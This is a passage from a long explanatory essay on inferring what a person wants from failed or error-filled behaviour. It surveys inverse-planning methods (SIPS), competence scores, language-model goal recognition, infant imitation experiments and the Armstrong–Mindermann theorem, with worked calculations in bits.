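They ran inverse reinforcement learning in two versions. The ordinary version samples states at random, because three of the tasks have too many to list. The "oracle" version is given the routes in advance, which no real observer would have, and concentrates on the states along them. The table gives results for flawed routes only, after the program has seen three quarters of each route. Each cell gives the share of cases in which the true goal ranked first, then the average computing time per move.

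| Task | SIPS | Inverse reinforcement learning | Oracle version | Plan recognition as planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67%, 2.3 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 79%, 0.2 s | 100%, 7.7 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 70%, 0.9 s | 33%, 133 s | 75%, 6.3 s | 83%, 3.1 s |
| Block Words | 97%, 4.4 s | 53%, 61 s | 93%, 2.1 s | 100%, 39 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 80%, 27 s | 5%, 1,040 s | 100%, 5.6 s | 100%, 330 s |

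SIPS does better than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on every task except Taxi, which has only 125 states. The times for the two inverse reinforcement learning versions are only roughly comparable because they come from a different computer and programming language. Plan recognition as planning is the most accurate method on every task, but it takes 3 to 12 times as much computing time as SIPS. For an observer who can wait, this older method looks better on accuracy.

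The measure leaves out SIPS's unusual feature, inferring goals from failed plans, though, because most of these tasks don't allow a player to fail irreversibly. The evidence about failed plans therefore comes from the individual examples and the pilot study. The accuracy figures may also overstate how well SIPS works, because the flawed routes came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes. When five people solved the puzzles, SIPS picked their goal in 79 per cent of cases in the gem puzzle and 73 per cent in Block Words, against 33 and 20 per cent for guessing. These results are encouraging because nobody had fitted the model to those people.

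An observer can do much worse if it misjudges what looks promising to the player. In one Block Words test, the simulated player used a fairly good estimate of the remaining work. SIPS found the goal in 77 per cent of cases when it assumed the same estimate, but in 33 per cent when it assumed that the player merely counted the completed parts of the goal. When the player really did just count, accuracy was about 40 per cent whichever estimate SIPS assumed, because such a player acts almost at random.

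### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

A player can make mistakes besides planning too little. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan, 2021) added two kinds of error to the planning model.

- A player can temporarily confuse the goal with a similar one. Someone who wants to spell "pear" may set out to build "paer". At each step there is a fixed chance that the goal turns into a scrambled version of itself or, if it is already scrambled, turns back.
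- A player can slip while carrying out a sound plan, for example by dropping a block in the wrong place. At each step there is a fixed chance of a random action instead of the planned one.

The researchers showed people animated routes, paused each animation at several points, and asked which goals were most likely. They paid participants more for putting probability on the true goal. They designed 16 routes for each of two tasks. Some routes had no mistakes, and the rest had one main kind of mistake.

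| | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 20 | 32 |
| People in the analysis | 18 | 27 |
| Routes each person watched | 16 | 10 |
| Mistakes in the full model | Plans and actions | Goals, plans and actions |
| Correlation of the full model with average human judgements | 0.87 | 0.86 |

They also tested versions of the model that left out one kind of mistake, and a Boltzmann model. The full model had the highest overall correlation in both tasks.

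In the gem puzzle, planning mistakes mattered most when the player got stuck or had to turn back. On one route, the player wants the red gem and uses its key on the first of two doors at move 8. Both people and the full model recognised the goal at that move, though people could see that the player would never reach it. The Boltzmann model instead lowered the probability of red and raised that of yellow, because yellow was now the only gem the player could reach without a key. But on routes whose only mistakes were a few false steps, models that allow only for slips in action did slightly better than the full model, and the model without slips did much worse. An observer of this puzzle therefore needs to allow for both planning mistakes and slips in action.

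In Block Words, the model without slips in action did worst on every kind of route. Including confused goals also mattered a great deal on the routes with misspellings. When the player built "paer", people settled on "pear" as soon as the four letters were in the tower. The Boltzmann model rated "reap" more likely, because "paer" can be turned into "reap" in fewer moves than into "pear".

The Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on the planning mistakes in Block Words. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that these mistakes took only one or two moves to undo, so random slips explained them well enough. A planning model seems to be worth using only when bad plans last for a while or can't be undone.

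There are two reasons for caution about these correlations. First, the researchers chose each model's settings to maximise its correlation with the same judgements they then compared it with, although the full model usually stayed ahead under the other settings they checked. Second, the fitted chance of confusing goals in Block Words is implausible. It was 0.2 per step, the higher of the two values they tried, and the chance of recovering was the same, so over a long task the model's player would have the wrong spelling in mind about half the time. This value may reflect which mistakes observers find easy to forgive without accurately describing how people spell.

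Observers can allow for a mistake without noticing it. After each of the last two routes, the researchers asked participants whether the player had made a mistake. When there was one, 81 per cent noticed it in the gem puzzle and 70 per cent in Block Words. They correctly identified a slip in action only 20 per cent of the time, but they still inferred the goals well.

### What the planning model and the competence score need to know

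SIPS and Kosoy's competence score both let an observer say that someone had a goal but pursued it badly, though the two methods start from different information.

| | SIPS | Competence score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | One route, which may be unfinished | A complete policy |
| Possible goals | A short list with prior probabilities | Every goal that a program can specify, with shorter ones favoured |
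| World | The rules and layout of this puzzle | A prior over all the ways the world could respond |
| Person | How they search, when they stop, and what looks promising to them | Nothing beyond a baseline of alternative policies |

The score measures how well a policy serves a goal, not why it falls short. A player who forgot about the second door and one whose hand slipped get the same score if their policies do equally well on average. SIPS requires a theory of the mistake from the start, but it can interpret a single failure. Such a failure adds nothing to the score if only arrival counts, as with the walker in the wood.

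Many puzzles give the score more evidence to use, but its lack of a theory of mistakes becomes a weakness. Suppose, with invented figures, that a player tries to get the blue gem in 20 mazes, succeeds in 14, and uses its only key on the wrong door in the other six. If a random player gets the gem in one maze in 1,000, "get the blue gem" scores 124.3 bits under a uniform baseline. The rival goal "get the blue gem, but where the direct route wastes the key, waste it" fits all 20 mazes. If a random player wastes the key this way one time in 50, the rival goal scores 173.4 bits. Even if its extra clause takes 25 bits to state, the rival goal leads by 24 bits. The goal of falling into three-move traps came out ahead in the same way for the hurried chess player.

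An observer could use a planning model in which someone who wants the gem falls into each of these six traps with probability 0.3, while someone who wants to waste the key always does. The goal of wasting the key then gains only 1.7 bits from each trap, or 10.4 in total, and loses 25 for its clause. The right goal, getting the gem, stays ahead by about 15 bits.

This protection also weakens as the mistakes accumulate. If a player falls for 15 such traps in a row, the evidence for the rival goal exceeds 25 bits. By then the observer ought to doubt the figure of 0.3, because a player who always searches too little will fall for the trap every time. SIPS cannot detect this because its budget settings are fixed. An observer who estimates the player's budget along with the goal, as Jacob and colleagues do, can avoid the problem.

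SIPS also owes much of its success to the list of goals. With three gems, naming one takes 1.6 bits, and any goal that isn't on the list has a probability of zero. The goal "open that particular door" would explain the failed route without any mistake, and SIPS rules it out only because the researchers didn't list it. Kosoy's score has to consider such goals, so the correct goal must score better than they do, either by being shorter or by fitting the rest of the policy better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the goals people pursue are "easily infinite" and treat the finite list as a limitation of their method.

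The model also leaves out mistakes caused by false beliefs about the environment, as Alanqary and colleagues note. A player who believed that a key works more than once would have made exactly the same moves as the one who got stuck, without any error in planning.

### Getting rid of the list

Later programs try to generate possible goals themselves. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes one for Block Words, in which the goal can be a word that nobody listed beforehand. The program proposes words that fit the blocks so far, then checks them against a model of a planner with limited search. When a player puts "i" on top of "n", for example, it may propose "pink".

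*Rational Inverse Reasoning* does this for robot tasks with real objects, and represents intentions as Python programs. A model trained on images and text proposes the programs. A planner then scores each one by how reasonable the demonstration would be if that program were the intention, and the model uses the scores to propose better ones. In new scenes, a robot that learned tasks this way had a success rate 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three, than a robot whose model planned without the scoring.

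These figures measure whether the robot can do the task afterwards, not whether the program can infer the goal of a failed demonstration. It may be unable to, because the formula that the method approximates gives a demonstration zero probability under any goal that the demonstration didn't achieve. The formula allows for clumsy movements and roundabout plans, but if someone got stuck, it would rule out the goal they actually had.

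The same thing can happen in programs that use a language model to turn a written description into a puzzle. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) combines a language model with a Boltzmann model whose values come from the lowest-cost plan to each goal. Taken literally, its formula gives an infinite cost to any move that puts the goal out of reach, which implies that nobody who wanted the goal would make that move. The paper says that the method covers unsystematic departures from the best plan, not the kinds of mistake that Alanqary and colleagues studied.

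The successor, *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), goes back to an extension of SIPS for the inference. A language model reads the instructions and pictures, then writes the puzzle's rules and a list of what the player might want or believe. The extended SIPS models players as choosing actions by a Boltzmann rule, using values estimated by a limited search.

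The researchers tested this system on five variants of the gem puzzle, each judged by 20 people. In one variant a key opens every door of its colour, so a move that would waste a key under the usual rules can be part of a good plan. The same pictures also appeared with the usual rules, so comparing the two reveals how much the written rules alone change the inferred goal. Ying and colleagues report that their system agreed with human judgements substantially better than language models that answered directly, even though it used a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and those models included OpenAI's larger reasoning model o3. Agreement was also much worse when the language model estimated the probabilities instead of SIPS.

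### Learning the mistakes from examples

A program can learn how people behave when they pursue each goal, instead of assuming a theory of how they plan. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains one policy for each goal on demonstrations by someone who had that goal, including their mistakes. The program then infers the goal behind a new route without planning, by comparing the observed actions with what each policy would have done and picking the goal whose policy is closest.

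They give the example of someone who leaves home either for a shop to the northeast or for work to the southeast. Two routes to the shop are equally short, but this person always takes the one that goes north through a park. If the person sets off east, a program that assumes efficient routes can't tell which destination they are heading for. A program that has data on their earlier walks infers that they are going to work.

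Elhadad and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect recogniser and falls with both wrong answers and missed ones. In a small grid maze with such habitual routes, their programs were nearly perfect, while a recogniser that had learned efficient behaviour by trial and error scored between 0.3 and 0.5. With wasteful behaviour, their programs scored about 0.1 to 0.3 higher than the older method. This is a mild test of flawed planning, because the wasteful players in the maze turned back and forth before each step but still followed the shortest route. With a simulated robot arm, the programs scored up to 0.4 higher when the movements contained random noise, and about the same or slightly lower when the movements were clean.

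A program like this could learn that someone who wastes keys wants the gem. It can do this because each demonstration is labelled with its goal, which an observer usually doesn't know. It also needs a fixed list of goals and separate demonstrations for each one.

*MindZero* (2026) trains a model to infer, from part of a person's route through a grid, which two coloured blocks they mean to put together. It uses a planner instead of human labels to estimate how probable each action is. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) treats people as limited in attention and infers which objects a driver tends to overlook. Its tests used simulated behaviour in driving scenes recorded on real roads.

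### Asking a language model directly

The simplest approach is to describe the puzzle to a language model, list the possible goals and ask which one fits the observed actions. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, did this for four planning tasks, including block stacking and deliveries by lorry, with an average of about 14 possible goals per problem. They gave the models between 10 and 100 per cent of the actions in each plan, without examples or extra training.

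The comparison method was based on landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a given goal must take at some point. It favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks among the observed actions. An answer counted as correct if the recogniser ranked the true goal first, alone or tied.

| Recogniser | Accuracy with 10% of the actions | Accuracy with all the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 98.8% |
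| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, looks best when there is little evidence, but partly because it names several goals at once. With 10 per cent of the actions, it named about five joint favourites on average. If we divide the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals named, it scores 27.6 per cent and the landmark method 39.4. GPT-4o barely improved with ten times as much evidence, so it seems to have relied on which goals sounded plausible. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the experiments, still missed the goal in about a fifth of cases after seeing the entire plan. The prompt made the models give their scores before their reasons, and Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether reversing the order would help.

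None of this tests whether a language model can recognise a goal from a failed plan. The researchers removed actions from the plans but never replaced any with wrong ones, and they leave incorrect actions to later work. They suggest that language models might handle such actions better than methods that assume flawless observations. The landmark method, at least, would have trouble with the player who wasted its only key, since that player never reached the later landmarks on the way to the blue gem.

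## Attempts that never succeed

Toddlers can work out what someone is trying to do from attempts that all fail. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested 18-month-olds, who are too young to explain what they think another person wants. An adult tried and failed to do something with a toy, then put it in front of the child to see whether the child would copy what the adult had done or do what the adult had been trying to do. Jacob and colleagues cite this experiment when they call inferring goals from completely unsuccessful plans a key human skill.

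Meltzoff's laboratory made five toys, so that no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard. The others were a box with a recessed button to press with a stick, a loop to hang on a prong, a string of beads to lower into a cylinder, and a plastic square with a hole that fitted over a peg. Forty children, in four groups of ten, each had 20 seconds with each toy.

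| Group | What the children saw | Trials in which they did the intended act |
|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | The adult did the act three times | 76% |
| Failed attempts | The adult tried three times and failed each time | 80% |
| Handling only | The adult handled the toy for as long, without trying the act | 20% |
| No demonstration | Only the toy | 24% |

The children who had seen only failures did as well as those who had seen the whole act. They took 5.1 seconds on average to perform the act, compared with 4.0 seconds for the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

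The adult usually missed differently each time. The stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then above it. The goal "touch the box to the left of the button" therefore fits only the first attempt, while "press the button" nearly fits all three.

In a second experiment, Meltzoff showed the dumbbell to 60 more children. Half watched a person try to pull it apart and fail because their fingers slipped off the ends. The other half watched two mechanical arms with pincers make the same movements and slip off in the same way. Both groups watched closely, but 60 per cent of the children pulled the dumbbell apart after seeing the person fail and only 10 per cent after seeing the machine fail. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age use goals to explain the movements of people but not of things.

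Strictly speaking, the children were wrong about the adult's intention. Meltzoff notes that the experimenter intended only to look as if he was trying. The children had no way of knowing this, like the opponents of the chess player who takes a bribe to lose and hides it.

### An intention or a toy that suggests its use

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, suspected that the failed attempts had merely drawn the children's attention to how the parts fit together. A loop next to a prong, for example, suggests hanging the loop on the prong, whatever anyone intended. They repeated the experiment with copies of Meltzoff's toys and added two conditions that gave no sign of a failed attempt. In one, the adult worked behind a screen, so the children saw the toy before and after the act but not the act. In the other, the adult held the parts close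 together for ten seconds and then put them back.

| What the children saw | Did the act, 19-month-olds | Did the act, 17-month-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | 76% | 70% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 44% |
| Toy before and after the act | 48% | 39% |
| Parts held close together | Not tested | 48% |
| Handling only | 25% | Not tested |

Seeing the failed attempts helped the children hardly more than seeing the parts near each other or seeing the finished result. When Huang and colleagues counted only the first thing each child did with a toy, the older children did the intended act in 60 per cent of trials after a full demonstration and 32 per cent after failed attempts. One would expect children who had recognised the adult's intention to act on it straight away.

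These figures weaken Meltzoff's interpretation without refuting it. Each group had only ten children, too few to show that 54 and 48 per cent are really the same. The older children who saw the toy before and after the act didn't differ reliably from the handling-only group either. Bellagamba and Tomasello found in 1999 that 18-month-olds did the intended act in 72 per cent of trials after failed attempts, and less often after seeing only the finished result. Huang and colleagues suggest that the children in their own study learned more because they also saw the toy's starting state.

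The basic result has held up better than its explanation. Huang and Charman (2005), in *Gradations of emulation learning in infants' imitation of actions on objects*, call it "well replicated" and list four studies. They showed 17-month-olds edited videos of the demonstrations, with either the toy moving without the person or the person moving without the toy's moving parts. The toy's movement alone worked as well as the full video, and the person's movement alone worked much less well. Showing only the toys' movement worked about as well for failed attempts as for successful ones.

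That is hard to reconcile with the mechanical arms, which moved the dumbbell much as the person did but didn't give most children the idea of pulling it apart. The dumbbell may be a special case because it stays in one piece throughout a failed attempt, so its movement reveals little about the goal and the child has to notice the effort. I would treat it as the best evidence that toddlers recognise an intention, and the loop and the beads as weaker evidence. Children can recognise the goals of some machines, though. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants*, a review of experiments with humanoid robots, reports that infants can do so with such a robot from the age of six and a half months, although 12-month-olds use a person's gaze, but not the robot's, to predict where an object will appear.

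### Helping someone who is stuck

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested whether children would help another person achieve an unfinished goal. They showed 24 children aged 18 months ten situations in which an adult ran into trouble. Each situation had a control version in which something similar happened on purpose. In one situation, the adult accidentally dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, and in the control, he threw it on the floor deliberately. A child who simply liked picking up markers would have picked it up in both versions.

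In six of the ten situations, the children helped reliably more often than in the control version. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once. They handed over objects, finished a stack of books and opened a cabinet for an adult whose hands were full. In 84 per cent of cases they did so within ten seconds, before the adult had looked at them or said anything.

Three young chimpanzees raised by humans handed their caregiver objects 5, 10 and 9 times when she was reaching for them, and 0, 3 and 0 times when she wasn't. They didn't reliably help with the other kinds of problem, even when the researchers made the problem more obvious and allowed more time.

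Younger children have the same difficulty. In *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age* (2007), Warneken and Tomasello tested 24 children aged 14 months in the six situations in which the older children had helped. Eighteen helped at least once, but as a group the children helped reliably only when the adult was reaching for something. In the situations with the cabinet, the books and a spoon that had fallen into a box, their behaviour did not clearly differ from that in the control versions.

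When a person reaches for an object, the outstretched arm shows what they want, and the child can help by handing it over. In the other tasks, the child must understand the goal and also know how to achieve it, so a child who doesn't help may still have understood the goal. Some of the 14-month-olds reached for the spoon through the same hole the adult had tried without success, although they had seen the flap at the side. That suggests they knew what he wanted but couldn't find a better way to get it.

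Some related findings about infants have held up less well. One well-known study reported that 11-month-olds expect a hand to keep reaching for the same object after that object swaps places with another. In *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019), several laboratories repeated the test together and found that infants instead expected the hand to follow the same path. According to Interaksyon's *Are we moral blank slates at birth?*, a replication attempt has also cast doubt on a 2007 study in which babies watched a character struggle up a hill, then preferred another that helped it to one that pushed it down. That study tested which characters babies prefer, and babies could have no preference for helpers but still understand that the climber wanted to reach the top. Neither result bears directly on the toy or helping tasks, in which older children act instead of looking or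 choosing a puppet.

### Twelve steps

The competence score for a failure depends on whether the goal gives partial credit, as with the walker in the wood. Suppose a task has twelve steps with four options at each, and only one sequence of choices succeeds. There are 4¹² = 16,777,216 possible sequences, so a random one succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁴. A person gets the first nine steps right and the last three wrong.

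| What the goal rewards | Share of random policies that do at least as well | Competence score |
|---|---|---|
| Success at this task | All of them | 0 bits |
| Right choices, at any of the steps | 6,571 sequences in 16,777,216 | 11.3 bits |
| Steps completed before the first error | 64 sequences in 16,777,216 | 18 bits |

The scores for the two graded goals differ by 6.7 bits on the same behaviour. Counting steps before the first error suits a task where each step depends on the one before, such as climbing a ladder, while counting right choices suits a task such as a quiz. If the observer picks whichever gives the higher score, the goal's description needs to include that choice.

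The graded goal, "complete as many steps as possible", also has close rivals. "Complete nine steps" scores the same 18 bits, and "complete exactly nine steps, then go wrong" scores 18.4, because 48 sequences satisfy it instead of 64. Both rivals have to specify the number nine. If that takes as many bits as picking one number out of twelve, about 3.6, the graded goal is favoured by 12 to 1 over the first rival and 9 to 1 over the second. These odds are modest after nine correct steps in a row because those steps are equally good evidence for all three goals.

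Now suppose that the person faces twenty versions of the task, each with its own solution, and can tell which version they are facing. They succeed at only one, and this time the goal gives no partial credit. The probability that a random policy succeeds at one or more of the twenty is about 20 × 2⁻²⁴, so the score is 24 − log₂20, or about 19.7 bits. A success rate of 5 per cent is therefore slightly better evidence of the goal than nine correct steps in a single attempt.

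Expected success over a range of environments is what counts, so a hard task can reveal a goal better than an easy one. Someone who gets all of twenty tasks right, with one step and four options each, scores 40 bits. Someone who succeeds in only two of twenty attempts at the twelve-step tasks scores 40.4. Someone who succeeds at only one of the twenty easy tasks does worse than chance and scores almost nothing.

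An observer who has seen a single failure has to estimate from it how the person would do in the other versions. Nine right steps followed by a wrong one suggest a person who gets each step right about nine times in ten, though one attempt is a crude basis for this. Such a person would complete all twelve steps 28 per cent of the time, or in 5.6 of twenty versions on average. A fixed policy has to succeed in six or more to match that, so the score for "succeed" is about 129 bits. The same person would fail any one attempt 72 per cent of the time, so the observed failure is unsurprising.

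All-or-nothing goals give misleading scores when a policy involves chance and the baseline contains only fixed sequences. Someone who picks at random at every step has a one in 16.8 million chance of succeeding. Only one fixed sequence does better, since all the others are certain to fail, so the formula gives the random picker the full 24 bits for "succeed". If the goal counts completed steps instead, the random picker completes a third of a step on average. A quarter of fixed sequences do better, so the score falls to a harmless 2 bits.

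### Tasks that nobody could complete

If only success counts and a task is impossible in every environment the observer considers, its score is zero whatever the person does. Suppose someone spends an hour trying keys in a lock that has rusted solid. The goal "open the door" scores zero bits, and so does "keep the door shut", which every policy achieves.

An observer can still infer the goal behind a failed attempt if the person made partial progress, as with the twelve steps. The observer can also consider variants of the task in which the attempt could succeed. If the observer's prior allows that the lock might work, trying each key in turn has a better chance of opening the door than kicking the wall, because one of the keys would open a working lock.

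The score does not depend on how likely the lock is to work. If the door can open with probability p, and otherwise every policy gets zero, then each policy's expected utility is p times what it would be with a working lock. Multiplying by p leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and the score depends only on the ranking. A lock with one chance in a million of working therefore gives the same score as one that certainly works. This suits people who keep trying when success is unlikely, but it also means that a far-fetched possibility can determine the whole score when all policies do equally well under the likelier ones.

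### Which environments to count

The MATS scholars who worked on a practical version of PreDCA's formula in 2022 were unsure which environments to use. One option is to start from the present situation, as the AI system understands it. But an agent that is about to die can't show any skill from there, because no policy would do much better than another.

The twelve-step task shows how much the starting point matters. A person judged from the beginning can get up to 24 bits for succeeding, but one judged after nine correct steps can get at most 6, because only three choices remain. After a wrong choice at step ten they can get none, like the planner that has used its only key or the chess player in a lost position. The researchers also considered starting from the beginning of the agent's life, but found this odd and hard to define.

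Another option is a simplicity prior over environments, which does not depend on the agent's current situation. The researchers object that this prior gives most of the probability to very simple, unrealistic worlds, so an agent that does well in those worlds looks more capable than one that does well in ours.

Suppose the simplest of the twenty versions has probability one half, and each later version is half as likely as the one before. A person who succeeds only at the simplest version scores 24 bits. A person who fails at that version but succeeds at the other nineteen scores slightly less, because those nineteen together are slightly less likely than the simplest one, so everyone who solves the simplest version does better than this person. If all twenty versions were equally likely, the same nineteen successes would score about 452 bits.

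When every version is given equal probability, the score depends on which versions the observer lists. One success in twenty scores 19.7 bits, and one in a thousand scores 14.0. Chance alone would produce about one success in 17 million. Leaving out versions that the person would fail raises the score, so an observer who chose the list afterwards could make almost anybody look competent.

Kosoy's ADAM also subtracts the number of bits needed to describe the prior, which penalizes a convenient choice. In the case of one success in twenty, the observer could assume that the person cared only about the version they solved. This raises the score to 24 bits, but specifying one version out of twenty takes 4.3 bits, which leaves 19.7, the same as with equal probabilities. In the case of nineteen successes, leaving out the simplest version also takes 4.3 bits, and the score is 452 bits with either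 prior.

Under the same accounting, the failure at step ten can also be explained by a false belief. Suppose the person would have got steps eleven and twelve right, and went wrong at step ten because they were sure a different option was correct. Their policy succeeds in the world they believed in, so "succeed" scores 24 bits without any partial credit. Describing the false belief means specifying one of twelve steps and one of three wrong options, which takes 5.2 bits and leaves 18.8 bits. For someone who chose at random at all twelve steps, the observer would have to describe a whole imaginary solution, which takes 24 bits and leaves none.

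## Why random errors do not favour another goal

An error can make a wrong goal fit someone's behaviour better than the right one does. The number of errors matters less here than whether a short rule predicts them.

| Case | Error | Does a short rule predict it? | Does it serve a rival goal? | Does the observer recover the intended goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker who wants exit A | Two wrong turns in ten | No | Sometimes exit B, by accident | Yes, by at least 3 to 1 over exit B |
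| Chess player who wants to win | Four blunders in 40 moves | No | No, "lose" would need far more | Yes, by about 104 bits |
| Chess player paid to lose some games | Losses in the paid games | Yes | Yes, and it is the real goal | Only by counting results, not moves |
| Chess player in a hurry | Ten three-move traps | Yes | "Win, but fall into traps" | Not with a uniform baseline, but yes with a simplicity baseline |
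| Typist whose finger slips | 20 wrong letters in 1,000 | No | Only the exact transcript | Near tie if the slips are fixed, yes if they are due to chance |
| Typist with a habit | "Teh" for "the" | Yes | The text with "teh" in it | Not with a uniform baseline, and a near tie with a simplicity baseline |
| Planner in a maze | The only key spent on the wrong door | Yes | "Open that door" | Yes, given a model of limited planning and a short list of goals |
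| Adult who fails with a toy | A different miss each time | No | No | Often, when the observer is a toddler |

If no rule predicts a person's errors, the intended goal explains the behaviour at least as well as any other goal. If a rule does predict them, whether this still holds depends on the baseline or on what the observer knows about how people think.

### What it costs to copy the errors

Suppose a person pursues a goal U but makes errors, and that it takes s bits to describe where the errors happened and what the person did instead. Let V be the rival goal that agrees with U everywhere except at those places, where it rewards what the person actually did. Under a simplicity baseline, V can't be favoured over U.

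1. Describing V means describing U and then listing the errors, so V costs about s bits more.
2. Take any program that does at least as well as the person wherever the person made no error. Add the list of errors and an instruction to copy them. The patched program serves V at least as well as the person does, and is about s bits longer.
3. Under a simplicity baseline, s more bits make a program 2ˢ times less likely. Different programs stay different after the patch, so the share of the baseline that serves V as well as the person does is at least 2⁻ˢ times the share we started with.
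4. The competence score for V is therefore at most about s bits higher than the score for U. V gains at most s bits and pays s bits, so at best it ties.

The argument ignores constants, such as the length of the instruction to copy the list. It also assumes that the effects of the errors add up separately, so copying one error leaves the rest of the behaviour as good as before. A wrong letter doesn't affect the next letter, but a planner who wastes the only key changes every later situation, and a patched program may have no plan for those situations.

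A less obvious condition is that step 2 starts from programs that match the person away from the errors. Another program might do as well on U by being right where the person slipped and worse elsewhere, but it loses that advantage when the patch is applied. Of the 56 walks that do at least as well as the walker for exit A, only 4 are right at all eight forks where the walker was right. Leaving out the other 52 does no harm in the wood under a simplicity baseline, because each needs its own list of exceptions and is therefore unlikely.

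Random slips can favour the wrong goal if we treat them as a fixed part of the policy and a cruder method does equally well overall. Suppose a chess player looks ten moves ahead but slips at random, and so plays about as well as someone who looks six moves ahead and never slips. The score for "win" then reflects only the six-move search. To match the player on the wrong goal, which includes the slips, a program needs the ten-move search and a list of the slips. Under the penalty on computing time from the example of the hurried player, the four extra moves of search add about 24 bits, so the wrong goal would lead by that amount.

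A goal that includes all of the errors ties with the intended text, but a goal that includes only some of them does worse. If a goal includes ten of the typist's 20 slips, the typist misses it in ten places, and so does a flawless copy of the intended text. The goal therefore gains nothing to offset the extra bits needed to list the ten slips. A goal that includes 19 of the 20 is still about 15 bits behind.

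Random errors can also bring behaviour closer to an unrelated goal, as the wrong turns sometimes did for exit B. But they don't favour any one goal, so this becomes less likely as errors accumulate. If the routes to A and B differ at half the forks, the chance that every error falls at one of those forks is two in nine for two errors in ten forks, and about one in 11 million for 20 errors in 100 forks.

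An observer who wrongly settles on V is wrong only where the errors occurred, since V agrees with U everywhere else. An assistant that copied the typist's transcript would still get 980 of the 1,000 letters right. But in chess, one copied blunder can lose the game.

### Why chance breaks the tie

The tie depends on assuming that the person would make the same errors again. If the slips are due to chance, as with the typist who hits the right key 98 per cent of the time, a flawless copy of the intended text serves the goal that includes the slips about as well as the person does. Listing the slips then gives that goal no advantage and still takes s bits, which for the typist is 11 or 12 bits per slip.

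This also removes the 24-bit lead in the chess example. The six-move search then does about as well as the player on both goals, so the goal that includes the slips gets no credit for the deeper search.

An observer who has seen only one record can't be sure of the policy, but can still compare how probable the record is under each goal. Suppose the person makes n choices, each of which goes wrong with probability ε, and the record contains k errors. If the person wanted V, then they made n choices without a single error. If they wanted U, they made k ordinary errors, but the observer doesn't have to pay for a list of them. The lead for U, in bits, is

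log₂ C(n, k) − k × log₂((1 − ε) / ε)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k errors among n choices. The number of ways in which each choice can go wrong cancels out, because a longer menu of mistakes makes the record less probable under U and the list for V more expensive by the same amount.

| Choices | Errors, at one in 50 | Lead for the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1 bit |
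| 1,000 | 20 | 26 bits |
| 10,000 | 200 | 286 bits |

Each error adds a little under one and a half bits of evidence for the intended goal, so the observer becomes more confident in that goal as errors accumulate, provided they occur at the rate the observer expects.

But the observer has to know the error rate from another source. An observer who allows one chance in 1,000 that this typist never slips can explain the 1,000 letters as a perfect performance of V, and the lead falls from 26 bits to about 6.5. A longer record doesn't help much, because a chance of one in 1,000 counts against V by only 10 bits and the lead can't exceed that, but a second copy of the same text helps more.

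### Errors that follow a rule

A rule takes the same number of bits to state however many errors it covers, which is why the goals that included "teh" or the three-move traps scored better under a uniform baseline. For the player in a hurry, each trap added about 9 bits of evidence for the goal that included the traps, and the rule took 40 bits to state, so five traps were enough to favour that goal.

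Under a simplicity baseline, the patching argument applies to rules as well as lists. If a rule of r bits produces the errors, V gains at most r bits by explaining them and loses r bits for including the rule. The trap rule gained almost nothing, because a two-move search falls into the traps without any extra instruction. The rule for "teh" gained as many bits as it lost, so the two goals tied.

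Chance can't break this tie, because the person will write "teh" again. The patching argument therefore protects the intended goal from random errors, but only partly from habits and biases.

### A theorem about goals and irrationality

The most serious objection is that people's errors are mostly not random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observing people's behaviour and preferring simple explanations is not enough to separate what people want from how they fall short of it.

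They describe a person as a pair of functions. The reward function represents what the person wants. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair is compatible with a policy if the planner returns that policy when given the reward function. They also assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and how the environment works, so the observer would learn nothing from watching further.

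Without any assumption about planners, every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward. If an assistant knows only the policy, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

Occam's razor does not rule out three degenerate pairs of planner and goal, because they are about as simple as any pair can be, even though a planner made up to fit the facts sounds complicated.

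- The indifferent planner always follows the observed policy, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.

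Any compatible pair already contains the policy, because applying its planner to its reward produces it. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy, and each of the three pairs adds only a short instruction to that description. In any reasonable programming language they are within a small constant of the minimum. (Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the true pair happens to be the shortest program of all, which is why they need the word "reasonable".)

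An especially troubling alternative to the true pair of planner and reward reverses both. A person who wants R and pursues it with planner p behaves identically to a person who wants the exact opposite of R and whose planner reverses its reward before applying p. The two reversals add very little to the length of a program describing the pair, so simplicity can't distinguish a person who wants to win at chess and plays fairly well from one who wants to lose and is almost perfectly wrong about how to do it.

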